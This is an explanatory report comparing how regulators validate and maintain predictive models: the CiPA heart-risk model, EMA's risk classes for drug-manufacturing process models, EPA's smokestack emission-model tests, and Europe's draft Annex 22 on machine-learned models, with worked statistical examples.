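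ICH deals with differences between laboratories through calibration. A laboratory that wants to use a qualified model first tests some of the original drugs. In the white paper's example, it measures eight drugs on four currents, for 32 experiments, and uses the results to set its own thresholds. For each later submission, it repeats four control experiments to show that its measurements have not shifted. Calibration removes consistent differences between laboratories, but thresholds based on eight drugs are less certain than thresholds based on 12. Because each laboratory sets its own thresholds, the learned part also differs between laboratories, so a regulator approves a procedure for fitting the classifier more than a fixed classifier.

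The white paper treats updates case by case. If new code only runs faster, the developer may just need to show that the outputs are the same and repeat an overall check on the old data. If the laboratory method changes, the developer may have to measure all the drugs again and repeat the training and validation.

### How much regulators use it

Regulators rarely seem to rely on the model. ICH made it an optional follow-up to the hERG and animal tests, and its results are only one part of the evidence. *25 years of applying the 3Rs principles in safety pharmacology* (2026), a review of alternatives to animal testing, reports no public statistics on how often regulators accept CiPA data and no published case in which such data were decisive in an approval. *Models of the human heart for biomedical research* (2026) cites CiPA as an example of growing regulatory acceptance, but so far that acceptance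 is visible only in the guidelines, not in regulators' decisions.

FDA reviewers describe a similar situation. Ji, Johannesen and Garnett (2025), in *FDA's insights*, counted 51 reviews from 2020 to 2024 that used the older laboratory (hERG) and animal tests, done to higher standards, to support QT data from people. The company behind Paxlovid, the COVID-19 medicine, had tested it in only ten volunteers, at concentrations too low to meet the usual rule, and the two tests made up for this. Ji and colleagues mention models of arrhythmia risk only as something that could help in future.

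A much simpler model has replaced many thorough QT studies. It is a regression, usually a straight line, that relates the QT interval to the drug's concentration in trial participants' blood. Thorough QT studies fell from 75% of the QT reports that the FDA reviewed in 2016 to 41% in 2023. In Europe, 81% of 110 requests for advice on QT questions sought a waiver, mostly on the basis of this regression, according to *A Conceptual Translational Bench-to-Bedside Cardiac Safety Framework* (2026). A reviewer can check the regression against QT intervals measured for the same drug, whereas CiPA predicts an arrhythmia so rare that a trial will probably never observe it.

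Formal qualification could make the model easier to use, but how to obtain it is unclear. Pomeroy's 2026 slides on the FDA's qualification programme for new methods list heart cells grown from stem cells as included, but put two question marks after computer methods.

The FDA's December 2025 guidance on drug labels also centres on the QT interval, according to the summary in American Pharmaceutical Review, *FDA Publishes Guidance with Recommendations on Including QTc Information in Drug Labeling*. A low torsade score does not change a QT interval that doctors have already measured. The model may therefore be most useful much earlier, when a company is deciding whether to abandon a drug that blocks hERG. Companies seldom publish those decisions, so outsiders can't tell how many safe drugs the model has kept in development.

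## Models that control drug manufacturing in Europe

The CiPA heart model mostly helps companies during drug development, but models in drug factories can affect every batch, and some determine which tablets reach patients. Factory models run for years while suppliers and equipment change, so regulators have to judge whether a model works at the start and how the company will keep it valid. EMA's Quality Innovation Group, a team of dossier assessors and factory inspectors that the agency set up in 2022, published preliminary advice on both questions in February 2024.

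### What process models do in a factory

A process model relates the conditions in a manufacturing step to the quality of the material that comes out. One common type is the soft sensor, software that estimates a property from other measurements. O'Connor, Chatterjee and colleagues (2024), in *An examination of process models and model risk frameworks for pharmaceutical manufacturing*, describe a soft sensor for a powder dryer. It estimates moisture from temperature, air flow and humidity, using mass and energy balances with fitted parameters. A controller used the estimates to adjust the incoming air. Drying took 20% less time, and the weight of the finished tablets varied half as much. The researchers work for the FDA and European regulators but wrote in a personal capacity.

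Other models track material through a continuous production line, where powder goes in at one end while tablets come out at the other. If a feeder briefly delivers too little of the drug, the line has to discard the right tablets. A residence time distribution (RTD) model describes how long material stays in the equipment. The simplest version treats a blender as a single, perfectly mixed tank:

dC/dt = (Cin − C)/τ

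Cin and C are the concentrations of drug entering and leaving the blender, and τ is the average time powder spends inside. The equation is a mass balance, and engineers fit τ to experimental data, so the model is a hybrid with one learned number.

Suppose τ is 60 seconds and a feeder drops to 80% of its target for 30 seconds. According to the equation, the powder leaving the blender is below 95% of the target from 17 to 57 seconds after the fault begins, so the line discards the powder from that period. If the true τ were 30 seconds, the powder would fall below the limit after 9 seconds, and the line would keep about nine seconds' worth of weak powder.

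A model can also replace a final test. Under real-time release testing, a company releases a batch based on data collected during production. For example, a near-infrared (NIR) sensor shines light on the tablets, and a calibration fitted to earlier samples converts the reflected light into an estimate of the drug content.

### Three classes of risk

The European Medicines Agency grades process models much as M15 does, by the other evidence behind a decision and the consequences of a wrong decision. It also considers the model's performance and the medicine, because an error is more dangerous when the effective dose is close to a harmful one.

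The group gives examples of three classes. Several of the examples concern critical quality attributes, the properties a medicine must have to be safe and effective, such as the right amount of drug in each tablet.

| Risk | Examples | Information about the model in the dossier |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Understanding or optimising a process during development; a simulation that runs beside the process without influencing it ("shadow mode") | A high-level description |
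| Medium | Setting limits for checks during production; an RTD model used with an NIR sensor; predicting a critical quality attribute when final tests continue | A detailed description, the assumptions, the type of data and a summary of the validation |
| High | An RTD model with no related measurement; real-time release testing | All of the above and a full validation report |

The RTD model can fall into either of two classes, depending on whether an NIR sensor also measures the powder. When the sensor shows weak material arriving earlier than predicted, staff can discover that τ is wrong. Without the sensor, the same error could go unnoticed, so the company needs more evidence for the model.

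At a June 2024 meeting, GSK described a similar progression for a freeze-drying model, according to EMA's *3rd Listen and Learn Focus Group (LLFG) meeting report* (2024). GSK rated the model low-risk at most when it helps develop the process, medium-risk when it controls the dryer while staff still test each batch, and probably high-risk when it replaces those tests.

### From impact to risk

The three classes come from an ICH working group's "Points to Consider", completed in 2011 and published in the United States as FDA's *Q8, Q9, & Q10 Questions and Answers* (2012). ICH sorted models by how much they affect quality assurance. Low-impact models support development. Medium-impact models help assure quality but are not the only indicator of it. High-impact models make predictions that are significant indicators of quality, such as a model that replaces a test of how fast tablets dissolve.

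O'Connor and colleagues call this approach one-dimensional because it considers only how much a model contributes to decisions about quality. They prefer the two dimensions of V&V 40, influence and consequence, which M15 also uses. They give the example of two NIR models that check whether powder is well mixed, one for a high-dose tablet at low risk of uneven content and the other for a low-dose tablet at high risk. Both models have the same influence, but the first might be rated low-risk and the second medium-risk.

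Their other examples show how easily a company could count a safeguard twice. They rate the influence of an RTD model as medium because an NIR sensor confirms the quality of the powder. They then rate the consequence of a wrong decision as medium because of the same sensor and the final tests. Under the FDA's draft guidance on AI, published five months later, companies would rate the consequence from the question alone, so the sensor and tests could not lower it. The consequence of tablets with the wrong dose could then be high, which might put the model in a higher class.

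The European drug industry's federation, EFPIA, wanted to give final tests even more weight. It argued in its *Submission of comments on 'Preliminary QIG Considerations regarding Pharmaceutical Process Models'* that a model, however sophisticated, is inherently low-risk if staff test the attributes it affects in the finished product.

That argument is reasonable for faults that affect a whole batch, but a random sample can miss brief ones. The feeder fault above would spoil about 40 seconds of production, or 0.14% of the tablets in an eight-hour run. A sample of 30 tablets would include none of the spoiled ones in about 24 out of 25 such batches. EMA's medium rating for an RTD model with an NIR sensor is therefore easier to defend than EFPIA's low one.

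### Evidence for a high-risk model

For a high-risk model, the company submits information on three sets of data. It fits the model to the training set, checks it internally on the validation set and tests the finished model on an independent test set. It also has to:

- report how many independent batches it used and how many samples it took from each
- show that the data represent the variation expected in routine production
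- justify the performance measures and acceptance criteria
- compare the predictions with a reference method or another justified comparator
- define the validity domain and estimate the model's uncertainty
- where relevant, discuss the edge of failure, the point at which the model stops working acceptably
- justify the disturbances it used to challenge the model, for example in simulations.

The number of batches affects the uncertainty. EMA's group suggests tolerance intervals, which are meant to contain a stated share of all future errors, including those from ordinary variation between batches. They are wider than the more familiar confidence intervals, which show where the average error probably lies.

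Suppose a model's errors in predicting drug content follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1.5 percentage points.

| Batches tested | 95% confidence interval for the average error | Tolerance interval for 95% of future batches, with 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | ±1.1 | ±5.1 |
| 30 | ±0.6 | ±3.8 |
| 100 | ±0.3 | ±3.3 |

If the largest acceptable error is 4 points, 30 batches are enough but 10 are not. A company that reported only the confidence interval would appear to pass easily with 10.

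If the company developed a high-risk model in a laboratory or pilot plant, it also has to show either that scale makes no difference or that the model works at commercial scale. This can be hard for freeze-drying. Industry models use equations for heat and mass transfer, but at least one also needs a fitted parameter because vials dry differently in the laboratory and the factory. O'Connor and colleagues report that one company used small-scale experiments and a drying model to shorten a commercial cycle from 80 hours to 42, and confirmed the prediction with a single full-scale run. One run can't show how much the error varies from batch to batch, but full-scale runs can cost up to $1 million for biological products, so companies have good reason to do few of them.

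The company normally keeps the algorithms and the mathematical treatment of the data at the factory, along with the checks on the code. ICH's earlier text was more demanding, because it listed equations and data pretreatment among the items a company could submit for a high-impact model. An assessor who has only the dossier can therefore compare a process model's results with its acceptance criteria but usually can't rerun the model. This makes the inspector's visit more important, and the inspector needs enough modelling expertise to know what to look for.

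The group's text lists hybrids as a separate type of model but, as EFPIA pointed out, sets no special requirements for them. According to EMA, the advice at the June 2024 meeting was to put the most validation effort into "the less known component" of a hybrid. This is sensible, but it does not cover errors in one part that the other masks, such as the wrong death rate in the bioreactor. To find those, a company would also have to compare the quantity passed between the parts with independent measurements.

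### A flow model joined to a near-infrared sensor

O'Connor and colleagues review a case in which Cogoni and colleagues combined a near-infrared sensor with a flow model of a continuous tablet line. The model uses mass balances to estimate the drug concentration leaving each machine. In related work on a commercial process, a model of this type was off by less than 1.5% when the line ran steadily.

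NIR readings depend on the powder's physical properties as well as its drug content, so a new batch of raw material can shift them. A flow model doesn't have this problem, but it can miss changes that its equations leave out. Combining the two methods gave results closer to laboratory measurements and still detected disturbances precisely.

The manufacturer Hovione presented a similar design for drying at the June 2024 meeting. An NIR sensor and a mechanistic drying model each estimate how much solvent remains in the powder, and a Kalman filter combines the estimates, giving more weight to the less uncertain one. For two independent estimates x₁ and x₂ with standard deviations s₁ and s₂, the basic calculation is

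x = (x₁/s₁² + x₂/s₂²) / (1/s₁² + 1/s₂²)

Suppose the sensor gives 1.2% solvent with a standard deviation of 0.2, and the drying model gives 1.6% with a standard deviation of 0.4. The combined estimate is 1.28% with a standard deviation of 0.18, slightly more precise than the sensor alone.

The improvement depends on the two errors being independent. Hovione's system also adjusts the drying model's parameters to match the NIR data, so an error in the sensor can spread to the model. If the two errors were perfectly correlated, the true standard deviation would be 0.24, which is worse than using the sensor alone. Hovione proposed a fixed upper limit on the uncertainty calculated for each prediction, but that limit would not catch this problem if the calculation assumes independence. Occasional laboratory measurements of solvent would catch it.

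Hovione rated the model medium-risk because staff monitor the process separately and test the solvent content before release. The rating would rise to high if the model replaced the solvent test.

### A hybrid model for feeding cells

Cells in a bioreactor need glucose, and the wrong amount can harm the cells and the product. In another case from the same review, Rashedi and colleagues built a hybrid model to control glucose feeding. A mass balance tracks the glucose, and a linear model fitted to data predicts the culture's next state from its current state and glucose level. The controller increased the yield and reduced protein impurities compared with a fixed recipe, and it could cut production costs by 5%.

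The controller makes validation harder because a wrong prediction changes how much glucose the cells receive and can move the process into conditions absent from the model's training data. At an earlier meeting, covered in EMA's *2nd Listen and Learn Focus Group (LLFG) meeting* (2024), the software company DataHow described one way to detect such conditions. Its bioreactor model combines material balances with machine-learned rates, much like Pinto and colleagues' antibody model. DataHow regards the learned part as the weakest, so it calculates how far new conditions are from the training data and treats predictions for distant conditions as less reliable.

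The meeting report doesn't give DataHow's formula, but Hotelling's T², a standard measure, shows how such a check works. For two inputs measured in standard deviations from their averages, z₁ and z₂, with correlation r, it is approximately

T² = (z₁² − 2r·z₁z₂ + z₂²) / (1 − r²)

Suppose that two inputs usually rise and fall together, with a correlation of 0.9. If both are 1.5 standard deviations above average, T² is 2.4, which is unremarkable. If one is 1.5 above and the other 1.5 below, T² is 45. Each value is ordinary by itself, but the combination almost never occurs in the training data. A validity domain that lists a separate range for each input would therefore include conditions in which nobody has tested the model.

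The check can't detect changes in something nobody measures. If a new batch of nutrients alters the cells' growth without changing the recorded inputs, T² will stay low while the predictions get worse.

### The maintenance protocol

For medium- and high-risk models, the European Medicines Agency proposes that the dossier include a maintenance protocol, a plan for handling changes after approval. In the protocol, the company sorts the updates it foresees by how critical they are and states which ones it can make within the factory's own quality system and which need a variation. It specifies what triggers an update, such as ten hours of operation, an alarm or a result outside the specification. It also lists the performance measures and criteria it will check after a change and explains what it will do if the model fails one.

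When a company must notify regulators of a change depends on the model's approved scope. Besides the intended use, the scope typically covers the type of model, the acceptance criteria, the validity domain and any reference method. The table below applies this rule to examples from O'Connor and colleagues. They rate changes by their effect on the model's performance and on product quality but do not discuss when to notify regulators.

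| Change | Severity | Likely route under EMA's proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Refitting an RTD parameter because a new supplier's powder flows differently | Minor | Factory quality system, if the model still meets its criteria within its validity domain |
| Retraining a bioreactor model on additional runs | Minor | Factory quality system, on the same condition |
| Changing an RTD model's structure to suit new equipment | Moderate | Depends on how the dossier defines the scope |
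| Accepting larger errors from a bioreactor model | Moderate | Variation, because the acceptance criteria are part of the scope |
| Changing the validation criteria for an NIR method used to release tablets | Major | Variation, for the same reason |

A company must submit an application to change a single threshold, but it may not need one to retrain a network, even though retraining can change every weight. This difference makes sense if the acceptance criteria cover everything important about the model's behaviour. If they cover only average accuracy, a retrained model could pass while doing worse on a rare type of batch. The company should include such batches in the tests it runs after each update, and assessors should check the list of tests before they approve the protocol.

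European companies can already agree on future changes with regulators through a post-approval change management protocol, but they still have to file a variation when they make each change. EMA explained at the June 2024 meeting that the new protocol would let companies make some changes without filing a variation. If a company departs from the approved protocol, it has to notify the regulator, and regulatory action follows.

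The meeting also discussed models that keep learning while in use. One participant suggested starting with periodic offline updates and using that experience to choose the criteria for the protocol. More updates could then be managed under the factory's quality system. Participants described these as initial thoughts.

### Continuous model verification

A maintenance protocol governs changes to a model, but staff also need to know when the model has begun to fail. In continuous model verification, the company compares the model's predictions with results from routine production after approval, following a second protocol that the regulator has also approved. If the predictions are poor, the company may retrain the model or review it more fundamentally. EMA's group recommends continuous verification when some validation data are not yet available at submission, although the company must already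 have enough evidence that the model suits its purpose.

For some models, regulators may also ask for a period of parallel testing, in which staff use both the model and the reference method. ICH's earlier text suggests repeating such tests at a frequency that depends on the risk.

Models used for real-time release testing most need verification and are the hardest to verify, because companies adopt them largely to avoid the laboratory test that would show whether the model has drifted. If staff test one batch in 20, up to 19 faulty batches could go out before the next check. The company can reduce this risk by running extra tests after a change of supplier or equipment, when drift is most likely.

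Staff can test an RTD model's prediction directly by lowering the drug feed, measuring the concentration in the laboratory and comparing it with the model's output. If τ is wrong, the predicted change in concentration will come earlier or later than the measured one.

### What industry asked for

At the October 2023 meeting, companies said they did not know which information had to go in the dossier and which could be kept at the factory. They asked for worked examples and common international rules, and several recommended V&V 40. GSK also proposed a register of well-established mechanistic models, so that companies would know which ones regulators were likely to accept. The 2024 text addressed the dossier question, but many companies thought it required too much.

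EFPIA wanted companies to keep the protocols at the manufacturing site rather than in the dossier, mainly because a company may need a variation whenever it changes a procedure filed there. It said this had already slowed the adoption of NIR methods. It also asked for a "no risk" class and a definition of hybrid models. The International Society for Pharmaceutical Engineering (ISPE, 2024) made similar points, asking the group to return to the term "impact", make the maintenance protocol optional and let companies verify models less often as they gain experience.

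An assessor can't approve future changes without knowing which ones the company may make alone. The dossier could list the classes of change, the triggers and the acceptance criteria. The detailed working procedures could stay in the factory, which would address the industry's legitimate concern about paperwork.

The medium class caused the most disagreement. In a regulatory filing, Boehringer Ingelheim used a mechanistic model instead of laboratory studies to set acceptable ranges for purifying a protein. It rated the model medium-risk because the model was the main evidence for those ranges. ISPE argues that development models should generally be rated low-impact, because the company has to validate the final process anyway. Roche rated a machine-learned model for antibody production low-risk, although it predicts variants that Roche had initially defined as critical. Roche reasoned that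 a person oversees every decision, the process stays within approved ranges and separate tests determine release.

EMA made some concessions at the June 2024 meeting. It confirmed that companies can leave a model out of the dossier if it only monitors a process and influences no decisions. Participants also agreed that predicting a non-critical attribute should not make a model medium- or high-risk. But EMA defended the term "risk" because it accounts for the other controls around a model. EMA promised to provide a glossary, link model risk more clearly to patients, and think further about medium-risk models and model maintenance.

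EMA was slow to publish a revised text. In December 2025, its *3-year rolling work plan for the Quality Innovation Group (QIG)* (2025) listed the document among work to finish in 2025 or 2026. In March 2026, the international drug industry federation still called it a draft (IFPMA (2026)). According to Cell & Gene (2026), EMA received similar requests in its 2025 consultation on separate draft rules for machine-learned models, where many commenters wanted it to judge digital twins by their risk instead of banning them outright.

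Companies are already using process models before the final text is out. FDA officials found that these models are increasingly common in applications for new drugs and biological products, and in later supplements to them, according to RAPS's *FDA review details use of manufacturing process models in drug applications*.

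## Emission models that replace instruments on smokestacks

In real-time release testing, a model replaces a laboratory test. American air regulators similarly let a model replace a measuring instrument on a smokestack, but the plant has to bring in an instrument at regular intervals to check the model.

Power stations and factories that burn fuel emit nitrogen oxides (NOx), which contribute to smog. Many have to monitor these emissions with a gas analyser that samples the stack continuously. *Tabular Machine Learning Methods for Predicting Gas Turbine Emissions* (Potts, Hackney and Leontidis, 2023) notes that analysers are expensive and need daily maintenance to keep their readings from drifting. A predictive emission monitoring system (PEMS) instead estimates emissions from process data such as fuel flow, temperature and pressure. Engineers have developed such systems for gas turbines since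 1973.

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) finalised Performance Specification 16, its test for predictive emission monitoring systems (PEMS), in March 2009. No federal rule then required a plant to use a PEMS, but a plant could ask EPA for permission to use one instead of an analyser.

### Which models EPA allows

EPA's definition covers almost any method of turning process data into an emission estimate, including "a conversion equation, a graph, or computer program". The model should normally have at least three inputs.

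The type of model affects what the plant has to disclose. Under EPA's *Performance Specification 16* (2017), a plant whose model is based on known physical principles must identify the assumptions and mathematics behind it. If the model comes from linear or nonlinear regression, the plant must make the training data available. EPA sets no separate rule for hybrids, so a plant using one would presumably have to provide both.

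Siemens Energy's chemical kinetics model is an example of the first type. Engineers simulated the reactions in a turbine's burner and condensed the results into a formula whose inputs include air temperature, air pressure and how the burner splits its fuel.

EPA has also approved learned models. EPA's *Approval of the Predictive Emission Monitoring System Installed on Unit GT3100* (2006) covers a neural network on a gas turbine in Dearborn, Michigan. EPA's *Request for Approval of Alternative Monitoring Systems for Units G1 through G7* (2012) covers trained models on seven turbines in Arkansas. Both plants belonged to emissions trading programmes, which have stricter monitoring rules than Performance Specification 16.

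Little seems to have been published on smokestack systems that combine physical equations with a learned component. EPA's *Approval of the Predictive Emission Monitoring System Installed on Unit 2* (2009), which covers a turbine in Minnesota, calls the software a "statistical hybrid", but EPA did not define the term, and it may mean a mixture of statistical methods. Researchers have combined physical and learned models for diesel engines. *Bayesian Calibration of Engine-out NOx Models for Engine-to-Engine Transferability* (2025) describes a model that couples an engine simulator with neural networks and another machine-learning method.

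### The initial test

The amount of testing EPA requires depends on how the plant will use the model. A plant that uses it only to report excess emissions needs at least nine test runs, while one that uses it to show continual compliance with a limit needs at least 27, plus three statistical tests. This is a simple form of risk grading with two fixed classes, so the developer doesn't have to rate the risk.

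The plant finishes training the model before the test begins. It also sets the minimum and maximum of each input, which together form the operating envelope, and explains how weather and the seasons affect the predictions. The test then has four steps:

1. The plant runs at a low load (no more than half its maximum), a middle load and a high load (at least 80%).
2. In each run, testers measure the stack gas with a reference method for at least 21 minutes and compare the average with the model's average over the same period.
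3. They calculate the relative accuracy. For a compliance model, they do so separately at each load, and the model has to pass at all three.
4. For a compliance model, they also test for bias, excess variance and poor correlation.

Relative accuracy measures error, so a lower figure is better:

RA = (|d| + cc) / R, where cc = t · S/√n

Here d is the average difference between the reference readings and the model's readings, S is the standard deviation of the differences, n is the number of runs and R is the average reference reading. t comes from a statistical table and is 2.306 for nine runs. The confidence coefficient, cc, grows when the differences are more scattered or there are fewer runs, which makes it harder for a model to pass by luck.

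The limit is 10% for readings above 100 parts per million (ppm) and 20% between 10 and 100 ppm. Below 10 ppm, the average difference may not exceed 2 ppm.

### A worked example

These invented readings, in ppm, come from nine runs at the middle load.

| Run | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 118 | 122 | 125 | 119 | 121 | 117 | 123 | 120 | 115 | 120 |
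| Model | 113 | 119 | 117 | 115 | 115 | 115 | 116 | 115 | 110 | 115 |
| Difference | 5 | 3 | 8 | 4 | 6 | 2 | 7 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The standard deviation of the differences is 1.87, so cc = 2.306 × 1.87/√9 = 1.44. The relative accuracy is (5 + 1.44)/120 = 5.4%, well within the 10% limit. With three times as much scatter, the relative accuracy would be 7.8%.

The model passes but reads consistently low. In the bias test, testers compare the average difference with the confidence coefficient (cc). The average difference of 5 is greater than the cc of 1.44, so the plant has to multiply all future readings by a correction factor of 120/115, or about 1.04.

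The bias test requires a correction only when a model reads too low. If the model had read 5 ppm too high, the difference would have been −5 ppm and the plant would not have needed a correction. Three of the seven Arkansas models read high by more than the confidence coefficient (cc) and passed without correction.

The variance test is also one-sided. In its approval letters, EPA divides the variance of the model's readings by that of the analyser's and rejects the model only if the ratio is too high. A model that halved the height of every peak would pass. It could also pass the correlation test, which requires a coefficient of at least 0.8, because its readings would still rise and fall with the true ones. Testing at three loads limits the problem because the model's average must be right at each load, but the model could still understate short peaks.

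### Checks after certification

The plant has to keep testing the model for as long as the model is in use. The trading programmes require more than Performance Specification 16 does at every stage.

| | Performance Specification 16 | Trading-programme approvals |
|---|---|---|
| Initial comparison | 9 or 27 runs | 720 operating hours, compared with a certified analyser |
| Sensor check | Daily | Every minute |
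| Short audit (at least 3 runs) | Quarterly | Monthly during the reporting season |
| Full audit (at least 9 runs) | Yearly | Once or twice a year, depending on the last result |
| Recertification | 9 or 27 runs | At least 30 runs at each of three loads |

For the short audit, testers can use a portable analyser instead of the reference method. The current text in the eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations, sets limits close to those of the initial test but omits the confidence coefficient. A plant that passes every audit in the first year and then the next full audit can replace the quarterly audits with one midyear audit. If it later fails, it returns to the quarterly schedule.

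Even a good model gives wrong emission estimates if a sensor fails. In the trading programmes, the software must compare each sensor with several others and calculate a substitute value when one fails. Engineers test this by disabling one sensor at a time and checking how much the emission estimate changes. If any single failure changes it by more than 10%, they set the alarm to sound whenever a sensor fails. Otherwise, they repeat the test with pairs of sensors, always including the one whose loss changed the estimate most.

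These plants also feed an old set of inputs into the model every day to check that it returns the same answer as before, which verifies the model but does not validate it.

### When the model fails or the plant changes

The plant has to repeat the initial certification if the model fails an audit, or after any change that could significantly affect emissions, such as turbine ageing or new emission controls. The deadline is 60 operating days or 180 calendar days, whichever comes first. EPA sets the same triggers for every plant, whereas under a European maintenance protocol the company proposes its own.

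A plant can't use the model's estimates to show compliance when an input is outside the operating envelope. If it certified the model at 80–100% of its range and wants to run at 50–100%, it has to test again.

Under Performance Specification 16, the envelope is a separate range for each input, with no check on combinations of inputs. The trading-programme approvals add such a check, in which the software searches the training data for a similar combination of the critical inputs and rejects the estimate if it finds none. At the Arkansas plant, the permitted range for relative humidity was 0 to 100%, which excluded no values, so much of the screening depended on the search.

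The consequences of leaving the envelope also differ. Under Performance Specification 16, the plant has no valid estimate for that period. An operator could benefit if emissions were high during the gap, unless another rule limits missing data. In the trading programmes, the plant has to report its maximum potential emission rate. For the Dearborn turbine, this was 0.275 pounds of NOx per million British thermal units (Btu) of fuel energy, several times its normal rate. Plants need allowances to cover the emissions they report, so operators have a financial reason to keep the model within its tested range.

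### How accurate the models stay

The best evidence on long-term accuracy comes from the audits, but EPA has published only a brief summary of it. EPA's final rule, *Performance Specification 16 for Predictive Emissions Monitoring Systems* (2009), reports that an "overwhelming majority" of the installed systems the agency had data on could meet the 10% limit repeatedly. The rule does not give the number of systems or the failure rate, and the data may leave out systems that operators had abandoned.

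EPA used these data to answer companies that objected to the 10% limit because analysers used for the same purpose had a limit of 20%. It replied that the 20% limit dated from the 1970s and that modern analysers do much better. One commenter argued that quarterly audits add nothing because predictive systems are inherently reliable. EPA knew of no data to support this and kept the audits.

Independent long-term studies are scarce. Potts and colleagues cite one in which Bainier and colleagues found that a first-principles system stayed accurate over two years.

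The approval letters cover shorter periods. The Dearborn network's readings correlated at 0.98 with the analyser's over 720 hours, and at 0.94 during startup and shutdown. For the Arkansas turbines, EPA lists relative accuracies of 1.4% to 3.2%. Applying the formula above to the average differences in the same letter gives 2.5% to 7.1%, assuming the figures labelled as variances are really average readings, as their size suggests. Both ranges are within the 10% limit, but the second leaves much less room for drift.

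Learned models can be more accurate than first-principles ones under familiar conditions. On data from Siemens test beds, Potts and colleagues found that XGBoost, a method that combines many decision trees, had a lower average error than the chemical kinetics model. But they split the data at random, so similar readings from the same turbine probably ended up in both the training and test sets. That favours the learned model, and the result does not show how it would perform on a new turbine.

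*A Multi-Plant Machine Learning Framework for Emission Prediction, Forecasting, and Control* (2026) applied the same training procedure to several cement plants and found that accuracy varied with the volume and frequency of each plant's data. The model for a plant with two years of minute-by-minute readings was accurate and stable.

### Operators' interest in low readings

The operator runs the model and benefits if it underestimates emissions. The one-sided bias test and the reporting of maximum emissions counter this incentive, but some weaknesses remain.

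A plant may do extra runs in the initial test and discard up to three at each load. Suppose the plant in the worked example did three more runs in which the model read 20 ppm too low. With all 12 runs, the relative accuracy would be about 11% and the model would fail. Without the three bad runs, it would be 5.4% again. The plant has to report the discarded runs, so a regulator can catch this by recalculating with all the runs.

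Drift between certifications is harder to catch. If a plant with a limit of 125 ppm emits 130 ppm and its model has drifted to read 8% low, the model will show about 120 ppm and pass the quarterly audit, and the plant will report that it complies. The trading programmes require a new bias test after each full audit, which should detect an error of this size. Performance Specification 16 is less clear, because its table of continuing checks lists bias correction for all systems but another passage exempts the yearly audit from the statistical tests.

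Operators can also choose favourable conditions for an audit. The yearly audit under Performance Specification 16 takes place only at normal load, so an error at low load could persist for years. In the trading programmes, each monthly audit should be done under different conditions from the last, as far as practicable.

The limits are loosest for the cleanest plants, where errors in the reference measurement matter more. One of the Arkansas turbines averaged about 0.028 pounds of NOx per million Btu. In its monthly audit, the model can be off by 0.020, about 70% of that average, and still pass. The average difference in the initial comparison was under 2%, so the audit could miss a large deterioration. Little pollution would go unreported, but a regulator should not treat a pass as evidence of high accuracy.

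### Why the regulator can rely on testing

EPA can accept almost any type of model because testers can measure the true emissions whenever EPA requires it. A quarterly audit takes an hour and a half of measurement, whereas checking a predicted drug interaction requires a clinical trial, and even a trial would rarely test a prediction from the CiPA heart model. Regularly re-testing an AI system requires a similarly quick way to get correct answers.

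The reference measurement also has to be more accurate than the model. Several companies doubted that portable analysers were accurate enough, and one commenter argued that an instrument accurate to 20% can't confirm that a model is accurate to 10%. EPA cited a study in which portable analysers gave results comparable to the standard methods. The study covered only two gas-fired sources, so it provides limited support for using the analysers elsewhere. However, plants can always use the full reference method instead.

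Frequent measurement reduces the need to understand how the model works internally. If two errors cancel out, as in the bioreactor, an audit can reveal them once conditions change. But if the sensor checks miss the fault, a model that fails the day after an audit could give wrong readings for almost three months, or almost six on the reduced schedule.

Potts, Hackney and colleagues (2026), in *Trust-Aware Predictive Emissions Monitoring for Gas Turbine Fleets with Limited Labelled Data*, show a way to estimate how far to trust emission predictions for turbines without reference measurements. They had operating data from 57 gas turbines but emission measurements from only one. They trained a group of neural networks on that turbine, then trained a second model to predict the networks' errors from signals such as how much the networks disagreed and how unusual the inputs were. They converted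 the predicted error into a trust score from 0 to 100.

On the measured turbine, the networks' confidence estimates were informative: the 10% of predictions with the highest confidence had an average error about a third of that for all predictions. On the other 56 turbines, confidence fell and uncertainty rose, as they should in unfamiliar conditions, but nobody measured emissions there, so the trust scores are untested on those turbines. The scores could help an operator decide which turbines to measure first, but Performance Specification 16 would still require each turbine's system to pass a test against measurements from its own stack.

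## Europe's draft rules for machine-learned models in drug manufacturing

In July 2025, European drug inspectors published draft rules, called Annex 22, that apply only to models that learn from data, whereas EPA accepts almost any type of emission model that passes its tests. The annex would join the EU's guide to good manufacturing practice (GMP) and supplement Annex 11, which covers computerised systems in general.

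EMA's inspectors wrote the draft with the Pharmaceutical Inspection Co-operation Scheme (PIC/S), through which inspectorates in many countries align their standards, according to the European Commission's *Stakeholders’ Consultation on EudraLex Volume 4*. The international drug industry federation, IFPMA, points out in *Artificial intelligence in pharmaceutical manufacturing* (2026) that the EU's annexes, unlike guidance, count as regulation and that other countries may adopt them through PIC/S.

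### Which models the draft allows

The draft, PIC/S's *Annex 22*, applies to machine-learned models in critical uses, which are those that directly affect patient safety, product quality or data integrity. These models must be static, meaning they do not change while in use, and deterministic, meaning they always give the same output for the same input. A deterministic model may still report a probability, such as a 97% chance that a vial is cracked, as long as the same input always produces the same figure.

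These conditions exclude models that keep learning in use. The draft also explicitly excludes generative AI and large language models, the technology behind chatbots. A company may still use a language model for non-critical work if qualified staff take responsibility for checking its output.

Freezing a model is useful because test results describe only the version tested. The case for determinism is weaker. It lets an inspector repeat a test and get the same result, but a deterministic model can also make the same mistake every time. For example, a language model that always chooses the most likely next word is largely repeatable but can still invent facts.

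### Describing what the model will see

A manufacturer that fills vials with an injectable medicine on two lines might want a camera and a neural network to inspect every vial and reject the defective ones. IFPMA explains that companies are interested in such systems because conventional inspection software rejects many good vials, which staff then have to inspect again.

Before testing starts, an expert in the process has to approve a description of all the inputs the network will receive, including common and rare variations. For vials, that might include glass from each supplier, air bubbles that look like particles, and scratches that look like cracks. The description also covers inputs that could cause the network to make errors and, where applicable, divides the inputs into subgroups. Five kinds of defect (particles, fibres, cracks, badly seated stoppers and loose caps) on two production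 lines make ten subgroups of defective vials.

Subgroups are important because a good average can hide a failure in one of them. In Pharmaceutical Online's *What Europe's Draft Annex 22 Actually Asks Of Human Oversight Of AI*, the consultant Sachin Bhandari describes a tool that graded the risk of incidents in a client's factories. The tool was trained on data from a site that made sterile medicines, but the client also used it at a packaging site. When it didn't find words from its training data, such as "sterile", it graded incidents as low or medium risk, although some were high-risk. Quality staff approved the grades because each one looked plausible. Reviewers found the error only when they compared several months of grades by site.

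### How many defective vials the test needs

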